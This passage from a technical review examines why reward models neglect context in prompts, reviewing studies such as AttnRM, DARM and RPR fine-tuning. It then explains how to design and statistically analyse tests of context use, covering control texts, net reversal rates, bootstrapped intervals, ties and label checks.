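*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly traces context neglect to parts of the training data where response quality depends only weakly on the context. That would fit the results for Prometheus-2, which was trained on examples with criteria but used criteria less well than two reward models that weren't.

Liu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that increases I(X; R | Y), the conditional mutual information between the context X and the reward R, given the response Y. This information is zero if the reward for a given response never changes with the context, and it reaches its maximum if the context can be identified exactly from the reward.

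A possible weakness of such a term is that a prompt offset can satisfy it. The shared-shift model scores the plain answer 2.0 for a novice and 3.5 for an expert, so the context can be recovered exactly from the score, and with two equally likely contexts the mutual information is the full 1 bit. But the model still prefers the plain answer in both contexts. Applying the term to reward gaps instead of raw scores would prevent an offset from satisfying it.

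Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy on data both like and unlike the training set, more consistent scores, and better language models after RLHF. Greater use of context by the reward model could improve accuracy and the resulting language models, but so could other changes.

### What reward models memorize

A model can also handle exceptions to its general rules by memorizing them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this by training the same small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. A pair's memorization score is the average probability the model gives to the correct choice when the pair was in its training data, minus the average when it wasn't. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.6, so the model evidently memorized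 the correct choice and would not have predicted it from the other pairs.

They looked for features that predicted memorization in two collections of human choices, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and COMMUNITY (137,000), and found three patterns.

- The models memorized pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response, although such pairs ought to be easy to judge from general rules. For PRISM, this may partly reflect the training method, which used the strength of each preference. But the pattern also appeared in COMMUNITY, where the model never received that information directly.
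- The models picked up accidents of data collection. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which of 21 language models had written each response. In COMMUNITY, the models memorized choices by a group of less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.
- On new pairs, the models leaned too heavily on simple signs of quality, such as length and compliance with the request. They had to memorize pairs in which a short answer or a refusal won.

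The last pattern is the most relevant to context. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. A one-word answer may have won because the user asked for one word. A model can lower the penalty on that pair by memorizing the answer, without learning to connect its length to the request.

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models are "not yet capable" of judging quality when it depends on context. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they never change the context of a pair. It measures associations between features and memorization, which they acknowledge are not causal estimates. They also held each pair out of training only five times, so the score for any one pair is imprecise.

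Removing a shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will use the context instead. *DynaCF* (2026) measures shortcuts by changing the chosen response's formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, the prompt and the rejected response the same. A large change in the reward gap between the two responses suggests that the model relies on a shortcut. But a model that ignored these features and the prompt would get a perfect score.

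### Attention to the context

Dou and colleagues studied attention inside the reward model. An attention layer lets each position in a text collect information from earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1. A scalar reward model computes its score at the last position, so they measured how much weight that position gave to earlier ones. They divided each context into five equal parts and reported the share of weight each part received in seven groups of layers.

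Averaged over the seven groups, the shares are roughly as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the input | 41% |
| Context, all five parts | 15% |
| Marker that closes the context | 34% |
| Response | 10% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model pays too little attention to the context and relies mostly on the response. But the response received even less attention than the context in these figures. (This assumes that the shares are totals for each part. If they are averages per token, the comparison would depend on how long each part is.)

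More fundamentally, attention weights don't show what information affected the score, because each position can draw on everything before it. The marker that closes the context comes after the whole request, so it can carry a summary of the request, and the positions in the response can also contain information from it. The last position could then use the context indirectly while giving the context's own words almost no weight. The opening marker can't contain any information about the request, because nothing comes before it. Its 41% share is probably a case of what Dou and colleagues call an attention defect, in which a language model puts a lot of weight on tokens with little meaning.

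A large attention weight can also have little effect. The model multiplies each weight by a list of numbers that represents the content at that position, and later layers may not use the result. To find out whether a reward model uses a detail, researchers have to change the detail, or the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the reward gap changes.

Dou and colleagues also report that on RMB, a benchmark unlike the training data, the model gave the context more attention when its verdict was correct. However, the published shares for the ten parts of the context add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect verdicts, so they show where attention went within the context but not how much the context received in total. The first fifth of the context received about 26% of this attention for correct verdicts and 17% for incorrect ones. Even this difference doesn't show that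 attention improved the verdicts, because the items with correct verdicts may have been different kinds of conversation.

### Training the attention directly

Dou and colleagues' remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual training objective. The first rewards attention from the last position to the relevant parts of the context, which GPT-4o or Llama 3 identifies beforehand. The second penalizes uneven attention, because the model could otherwise satisfy the first term by attending to only a few words.

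They tested the trained models on three sources of data that differed from the training set:

| Training method | WebGPT | SHP | RMB, helpful | RMB, harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.21% | 52.05% | 56.24% | 66.68% | 58.80% |
| WARM | 62.55% | 53.19% | 57.03% | 67.41% | 60.05% |
| AttnRM | 62.59% | 53.97% | 58.08% | 68.31% | 60.74% |

AttnRM improved accuracy by about 2 points on average. WARM, which combines several reward models and doesn't target attention, improved it by about 1.3. Since a method not aimed at context can produce most of a gain this size, the accuracy figures can't show that AttnRM made the model use context more.

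The results after reinforcement learning are more suggestive. Dou and colleagues compared language models trained with AttnRM to models trained with an ordinary reward model. On summaries, the AttnRM models won 62% of comparisons and lost 29%. Their lead was smaller on questions about helpfulness (38% to 22%) and harmlessness (36% to 20%), where ties were more common. Judging a summary requires the source text, so if AttnRM uses context better, we would expect a larger gain there. But these comparisons measure the quality of the final responses, which depends on much more than how the reward model uses context.

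Directing attention to the relevant parts of the context also seems to help. On prompts like those in training, AttnRM won 57.5% of comparisons that were not ties when it encouraged attention to the whole context, and 63.8% when it encouraged attention to the parts GPT-4o selected as relevant. On other prompts, the gap was smaller (62.8% versus 65.1%).

### Fine-tuning on reversals

Pitis and colleagues instead changed the training data, fine-tuning Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples from RPR Criteria, RPR Scenarios and UltraFeedback. In RPR, the context determines which response is right, so features of the responses alone don't predict the label, as in the 50% row of the first table. The model can lower its penalty on the RPR examples only by using the context or by memorizing the examples.

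This experiment measured context use directly, unlike most of those above. The first two tests in the next table use new prompts from the same source as the training data. The profile test reuses RPR's prompts and responses with a new kind of context, and Multifaceted Bench has new prompts, responses and contexts.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RPR Criteria | 0.867 | 0.985 |
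| RPR Scenarios | 0.749 | 0.962 |
| RPR with user profiles | 0.707 | 0.803 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 0.679 | 0.787 |

On scenarios, the net reversal rate rose from 50% to 92%, and accuracy was about as high as that of the human checkers (0.950 on 100 items). Mistral RM's earlier trouble with scenarios therefore did not come from its size or design. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test scenarios from the same instructions, so the reward model may have learned how GPT-4 Turbo's scenarios imply a criterion as well as how to use a scenario.

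The result on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence of a general ability, because another team wrote those system prompts and responses. Fine-tuning raised the net reversal rate there from 36% to 57% and removed about a third of the errors, compared with 85% on RPR Scenarios. Some of the remaining errors probably come from Multifaceted Bench's looser labels, so the gap between the two benchmarks overstates how much of the skill failed to transfer.

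The Negative criterion, which asks for bad responses, is a harder test of transfer. When Pitis and colleagues added it, Mistral RM's agreement with the Chatbot Arena labels fell from 0.776 to 0.648 before fine-tuning and from 0.772 to 0.518 after. Reversing every preference would have lowered the fine-tuned model's agreement to 0.228, so its drop was 47% of a full reversal, compared with 23% before fine-tuning. On Preference Bench, fine-tuning raised this share from 49% to 75%.

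The score of 0.518 is a clear improvement, but the model is still far from reliably following the context. This shortfall is probably because the paired responses in RPR are similar in quality, so the model rarely has to choose a much worse one during training. Training on cases where it does might help, though developers may not want a reward model that prefers bad answers because of a single added sentence.

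Fine-tuning also changed how much the model gained from helpful context on ordinary benchmarks:

| Benchmark and context | Gain before fine-tuning | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HHH, criterion for each subset | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |
| RewardBench, criterion for each subset | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena, guessed criterion | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Chatbot Arena, criterion inferred from the user's choice | 8.3 points | 13.7 points |

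HHH is so small that its change amounts to about four items. On Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned model gained more from criteria written with knowledge of the user's choice and less from criteria that GPT-4 Turbo guessed. A model that follows context closely also follows a wrong guess closely, so the quality of the context matters more as context use improves. Accuracy without context hardly changed on HHH and Chatbot Arena and rose by 2 points on RewardBench, so the model did not lose its general judgment.

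*MetaRubric* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards based on written criteria. It pairs each prompt with a version that changes only one relevant fact, such as the user's age from 40 to 60. Comparing the two shows which criteria depend on that fact. A response earns credit for a criterion only if it covers the point and supports it, and a separate reader checks whether the relevant facts can be recovered from the response. The method then trains a language model on both versions. Unlike an RPR criterion, the changed fact doesn't describe the better response, so the reward has to connect that fact to the better response.

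### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose another way to strengthen the prompt's influence. They assume that a response combines the intention behind the prompt with features unrelated to it, such as padding or flattery. Several responses to the same prompt share that intention, and their unrelated features should average out.

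They therefore trained a simple decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. The training set had 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The decoder's squared error, s, is the alignment score, so a lower score means that the response matches the prompt better. They add the scores of the chosen and rejected responses to the reward model's training penalty:

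−log σ(Δ + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)).

If the chosen response matches the prompt better, the added term is negative and the model needs a larger gap to reach the same penalty. A pair with a gap of 1 normally has a weight of 0.27 in the training update. An added term of −1 raises that weight to 0.50, and a term of +1 lowers it to 0.12. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs where people chose the response that fits the prompt better.

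The decoder preferred the original response to a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It preferred the chosen response to the rejected one in only 48.7% of cases, about chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the score adds something new to human preferences. It also means the score is of little use for judging which of two ordinary responses is better.

Their accuracy results on RewardBench, weighted by the number of items, were:

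| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | With alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.46% | 75.51% | 74.54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

The larger model improved most on reasoning, from 82.88% to 89.87%, while its safety score fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. Lu and colleagues expected trouble with safety, because refusing a harmful request may seem off-topic. They switch off the added term when the chosen response fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

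Like the other RewardBench results, these measure general accuracy. A smaller experiment comes closer to measuring context use. Lu and colleagues wrote two long versions of a good response, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9B model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the new one did so 64.2% of the time. The ordinary model failed here even though most reward models easily detect a response to an entirely different prompt. But the experiment doesn't isolate context use, because the prompt stayed the same throughout and a model could notice some drift from the response alone, such as a sudden change of subject.

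The main assumption of Lu and colleagues' method, that features such as length are independent of the prompt's intention, may also be wrong in the cases that matter most for added context. The assumption is reasonable for padding, but a system prompt may ask for short answers, a user may want a detailed one, and the requests in RMGAP are specifically about differences in style. A decoder trained to ignore style might weaken the reward model's response to such instructions.

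### Reward models that read a rubric

Another approach is to put written criteria in every training example. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this to train generative judges, which take a task, one or two responses and a rubric, then write out their reasoning and a verdict. The paper calls these judges "rubric-agnostic", meaning that a user can supply any rubric without retraining them.

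The researchers drew 20,000 examples from 45 public sources and had DeepSeek-R1 explain its judgment of each. They kept about 14,000 examples where its verdict matched the label, then removed those that a small model always got right to make a smaller set of 4,000.

Training on the 14,000 examples raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on RM-Bench from 81.5% to 84.0%. On FeedbackBench, where specific rubrics determine the scores, its rank correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.67 to 0.72. Prometheus-2 reached 0.79, but it had been trained on similar data. These figures measure how accurately the judges score responses, and the rubric was present in every test.

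An experiment without rubrics provides some evidence that they matter:

| Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench | BBH | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rubrics | 83.5% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 94.5% |
| Without rubrics | 76.3% | 87.9% | 85.1% | 91.9% |

However, accuracy also fell on BBH and MMLU-STEM, which test reasoning and scientific knowledge. A correct answer to a science question is correct under any sensible rubric. The rubrics may therefore have helped partly by explaining the task, which would not require the judge to adapt to different standards.

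The training data may also do little to teach a judge to adapt to the rubric. Anugraha and colleagues reused or generated specific rubrics for examples with a single scored response, but for comparisons and true-or-false judgments they used templates in three wordings. When the rubric is much the same for every comparison, a judge gains little in training from using its details. Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test item requires generalization because its rubric is new, but that is a weaker requirement than RPR's reversals, where changing the context changes which response is preferred.

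## How to build a test of context use and read its score

When a reward model's accuracy rises after someone adds context, the cause may be what the context says, the extra text itself or a general nudge to judge more carefully. Few of the studies above ran enough controls to tell these causes apart. A single test can largely separate them if it presents the same pairs of responses under five conditions. The table shows these conditions for the expert's half of the hash-table example, where the dense answer should win.

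| Condition | Text added to the request |
|---|---|
| No context | None |
| True context | The user has spent ten years building database engines. |
| Context from another item | The user is planning a party for nine colleagues. |
| Neutral text of equal length | This request arrived through the website on Tuesday afternoon. |
| Paraphrase of the true context | Designing storage software has been this person's job for a decade. |

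The novice's half needs its own true context, borrowed context and paraphrase, but both halves share the no-context and neutral inputs. Each pair of responses therefore appears with eight inputs, three for each half and two shared. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so 400 pairs require 6,400 scores.

### What each comparison rules out

- Comparing the true context with no context shows whether the context has any effect. On an ordinary benchmark, it also shows how much of the accuracy comes from general quality.
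- Comparing the true context with neutral text rules out an effect of the longer input.
- Comparing it with another item's context rules out an effect that any context of the same kind would have. Hong and colleagues' scrambled profiles, for example, still produced 43% of the true profiles' effect.
- Comparing it with the paraphrase rules out dependence on particular words, as long as the paraphrase avoids words that appear in either response.

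Accuracy alone is not enough for these comparisons on reversal pairs. No context, neutral text and a randomly borrowed context all give no clue to the label, so accuracy should be about 50% under each, whatever the model does. A clearly different figure suggests a fault in the test.

The informative measure is how often each added text changes the verdict the model gave without context or, for a scalar model, how far the text moves the reward gap. A model that used context perfectly would change its verdict for exactly one of the two texts in each pair. If neutral text also changed 20% of a model's verdicts, adding text would be affecting the model regardless of the text's content.

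### Choosing the control texts

*Less Is Personal* (2026), which tests language models that write for particular users, varies how closely the borrowed context in its controls resembles the true one. The closest control replaces one of the user's records with another user's record of similar content and relevance. Looser controls use a random user's record or a whole profile. Another control keeps the user's own history but shuffles which action goes with which situation.

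Borrowed contexts that closely match the original make a stricter test, but they are more likely to support the original label by accident. A network engineer's profile, for example, would still support the dense answer about hash tables, so someone has to check for this. Researchers can also change one fact at a time. When Hong and colleagues changed only the user's expertise, their evaluator's accuracy on style shifted by 11 points, while changing the user's location had almost no effect.

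Neutral text must not express a preference. Even "The user doesn't mind how technical the answer is" gives information about the user, so *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) treats a profile that declares neutrality and one that gives no information as different conditions.

Paraphrases need checking too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model reword 519 prompts and rejected rewordings that were too short or repeated the original. The 50 prompts they had to drop were much longer than the rest (a median of 113 words against 40), so the remaining sample was slightly easier to paraphrase than real prompts. A second model judged that 90% of the accepted paraphrases preserved the task.

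Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how stable their rankings are under paraphrase. On RMGAP, Zhou and Li found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B both ordered about 70% of pairs correctly. Skywork ranked all four responses identically across three paraphrases 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B, which wrote out a full ranking, did so 16% of the time.

### Two models with the same score

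Suppose two models judge the same 400 reversal pairs. Each model's net reversal rate is the share of pairs it gets right under both contexts minus the share it gets wrong under both.

| | Right under both | Same verdict under both | Wrong under both | Accuracy | Net reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 | 200 | 40 | 65% | 30% |
| Model B | 120 | 280 | 0 | 65% | 30% |

Model B changes its verdict in only 30% of pairs, but always in the right direction, so its problem is context neglect. Model A changes its verdict in 50% of pairs, and a fifth of those changes are wrong, so making it more sensitive to context might not help.

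Model A could also be Model B with added noise. If Model A guessed at random on 160 of the pairs where Model B never changes its verdict, it would on average get 40 right under both contexts and 40 wrong under both, which matches the totals in the table.

Rerunning the test on identical inputs would reveal this, because a judge that guessed on those pairs would change about 160 of its 800 verdicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no real difference to find. A scalar reward model gives the same scores every time, so its 40 wrong reversals would have to be reactions to the text.

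### Why to resample pairs

You can calculate a confidence interval by scoring each pair +1 if the model is right under both contexts, 0 if its verdict stays the same and −1 if it is wrong under both. The average score is the net reversal rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of independent units, which here are pairs.

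For Model A, the variance is 0.50 − 0.30² = 0.41. The standard error is √(0.41/400) = 0.032, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 30% ± 6.3 points, or about 24% to 36%. Model B's variance is 0.21, so its interval is narrower, at ± 4.5 points. Halving either interval would take 1,600 pairs.

Treating the 800 halves as independent would give ± 6.6 points for both models, which is far too wide for Model B. The halves are not independent, because a pair with an unchanged verdict always contains one right answer and one wrong one. A model that ignored the context entirely would score exactly 50% on every sample of pairs, so its accuracy would have no sampling error, but the formula for independent items would give a margin of ± 3.5 points.

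Treating related items as independent usually makes confidence intervals too narrow, because related items tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when grouping questions by passage and 0.44 when treating them as independent. Paraphrases and repeated samples from a judge carry the same risk, as does RMGAP, which draws 36 comparisons from each set of four responses.

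A bootstrap can handle all of these cases. It draws 400 pairs at random with replacement, keeps both halves and all five conditions of each pair together, and recalculates the results. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several pairs share a request, the bootstrap should draw requests instead. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way.

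Researchers can also estimate the difference between conditions more precisely by comparing results pair by pair, since the same pairs tend to be hard under every condition. On ordinary benchmarks, Hong and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which two conditions give different results. If 30 verdicts are right only with the true context and 12 are right only with a borrowed one, 42 flips of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

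To conclude that a model ignores context, researchers have to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none, and the whole interval around the result has to fall inside that range. If the limit is 5 points either way, a net reversal rate of 2% with an interval from −3% to 7% is inconclusive, because the interval extends past 5%. Researchers also have to check what share of verdicts stayed the same, because a model that reversed its verdict wrongly as often as rightly would also have a net rate of zero.

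### Ties, response order and sampling

Ties should get half credit on reversal pairs, since counting them as errors can push a judge's score below chance, as it did on RMGAP. Averaging several ratings doesn't eliminate ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from each of two Claude models, and the averages tied on 27% and 36% of pairs. The tie rate should appear next to the score, since a judge that rates both responses 8 out of 10 under every context also ignores the context.

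Response order matters for judges that see both responses at once. Hong and colleagues found only a small average bias towards one position, but swapping the responses changed 9.3% of verdicts. They therefore ran both orders and averaged the results. If a judge gives response 1 a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and a 55% chance when it comes second, the average is 62.5%.

Order can matter much more when the responses are similar. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, two judges compared responses from language models that differed only slightly in training. One judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other for 8% to 12%.

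If a test shuffles the response order separately for each half of a reversal pair, a judge that always picks the first response will appear to change its preference in half of the pairs, even though it doesn't use the context. Keeping the order fixed within each pair, then repeating the whole pair with the responses swapped, avoids this.

Many judges also give different verdicts when asked the same question twice. Miller recommends averaging several samples or, for judges that don't write out their reasoning, using the probabilities they assign to each verdict. Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes the output repeatable, but it turns a 55% preference into a definite choice. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove.

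### Where the context goes in the input

Context can go in the system prompt, the user's message or the instructions to the judge, and a model may use it in one place but not in another. Pitis and colleagues gave the criterion to their general-purpose judges as a grading instruction, but gave it to Mistral RM within a request to continue a conversation. Differences between these models' scores may therefore be partly due to the prompts.

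Training on a test's format can raise a model's score even when the training data barely require the context. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Mistral RM on 40,000 examples from Preference Collection, the training set for Preference Bench, where the criterion rarely affects the answer. Accuracy rose from 0.867 to 0.908 on RPR Criteria and from 0.749 to 0.798 on RPR Scenarios, but fell from 0.679 to 0.641 on Multifaceted Bench. Familiarity with the format may explain some of the gains, but the model may also have learned something about criteria.

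If a reward model ignores a fact in a profile field, researchers can test whether the format is the problem by moving the fact into the user's message. The user could write, "I've spent ten years building database engines. Why does looking something up in a hash table take the same time however large it is?" If the model prefers the dense answer only after this change, it can use the fact, and the profile format caused the failure. Researchers can also put an explicit criterion in the profile field, such as "prefer the more technical answer", to check whether the model uses that field at all.

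Simple technical faults can look like context neglect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut inputs longer than 4,096 tokens from the right, where the response is. Very few of their inputs exceeded the limit, but a long profile could push part or all of both responses out of the input, leaving the model with little to compare. They also checked their set-up by reproducing published benchmark scores, and came within 1 point in all twelve comparisons. This check is easy to run before adding any context.

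### Checking the labels

People should judge a sample of the pairs with and without the context. They should agree with the label when they see the context and be divided, or at least hesitant, when they don't. If nine in ten people prefer the same response without context, the pair tests whether context can override a large difference in quality, which is a harder task. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) collected judgments both ways from people and models, using follow-up questions and answers as the context.

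The two halves of a pair should go to different people, because anyone who sees both contexts can guess that the answer is meant to reverse. The sample also has to be large enough. Pitis and colleagues' check of 100 items per version gave intervals of 94% to 100% for criteria and 91% to 99% for scenarios. These intervals rule out widespread errors but not a 5% error rate.

The model that writes or labels the data should not also be tested as a judge, since it may favour its own writing or repeat its own mistakes. This overlap is common. GPT-4 Turbo wrote RPR and was also tested on it, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the responses in Personalized RewardBench and then scored highest on it. In RMGAP, DeepSeek-V3.2 helped check the data's quality and was later one of the judges.

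A strong judge that receives the explicit criteria gives an upper bound on the score. Ma and colleagues got a bound of 98% to 99% with Gemini 3 Flash. In their data, a more independent judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored the responses against the same criteria and rated the chosen one higher in 2,759 of 2,830 pairs (97.5%). The high bound therefore doesn't depend on Gemini recognizing its own work.

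The bound applies to a judge that already knows the standard, so criteria that reveal the label will inflate it. The bound is still useful for scaling a model's result. If a judge with explicit criteria scores 95% on a set of reversal pairs, its net reversal rate is 90%, and a model with a net reversal rate of 30% has achieved a third of the bound.

### Common results and their readings

| Result | What it supports |
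|---|---|
| Accuracy is high without context. | The labels mostly follow general quality or clues in the responses. High accuracy with context is then weak evidence of context use. |
| The true context raises accuracy, but another item's context raises it just as much. | The gain comes from having context of that kind. There is no evidence that the model uses its content. |
| The true context reverses verdicts correctly, while neutral and borrowed texts change few. | The model uses the context's content. |
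| The effect disappears when the context is paraphrased. | The model probably relies on particular words, unless the paraphrase lost the meaning. |
| Few verdicts change in one format, but many change correctly in another. | The model can use the information, and the first format gets in the way. |
| An explicit criterion reverses verdicts, but a scenario implying it does not. | The model can apply the standard but doesn't infer it from the scenario. |
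| Many pairs are wrong under both contexts. | The judge is noisy or misreads the context. A repeat with identical inputs can separate the two. |
| Accuracy is far below 50% on reversal pairs. | Ties may be counting as errors, or some labels may be the wrong way round. |
| The net reversal rate is near zero, with a wide interval. | The test has too few pairs to show either context use or neglect. |
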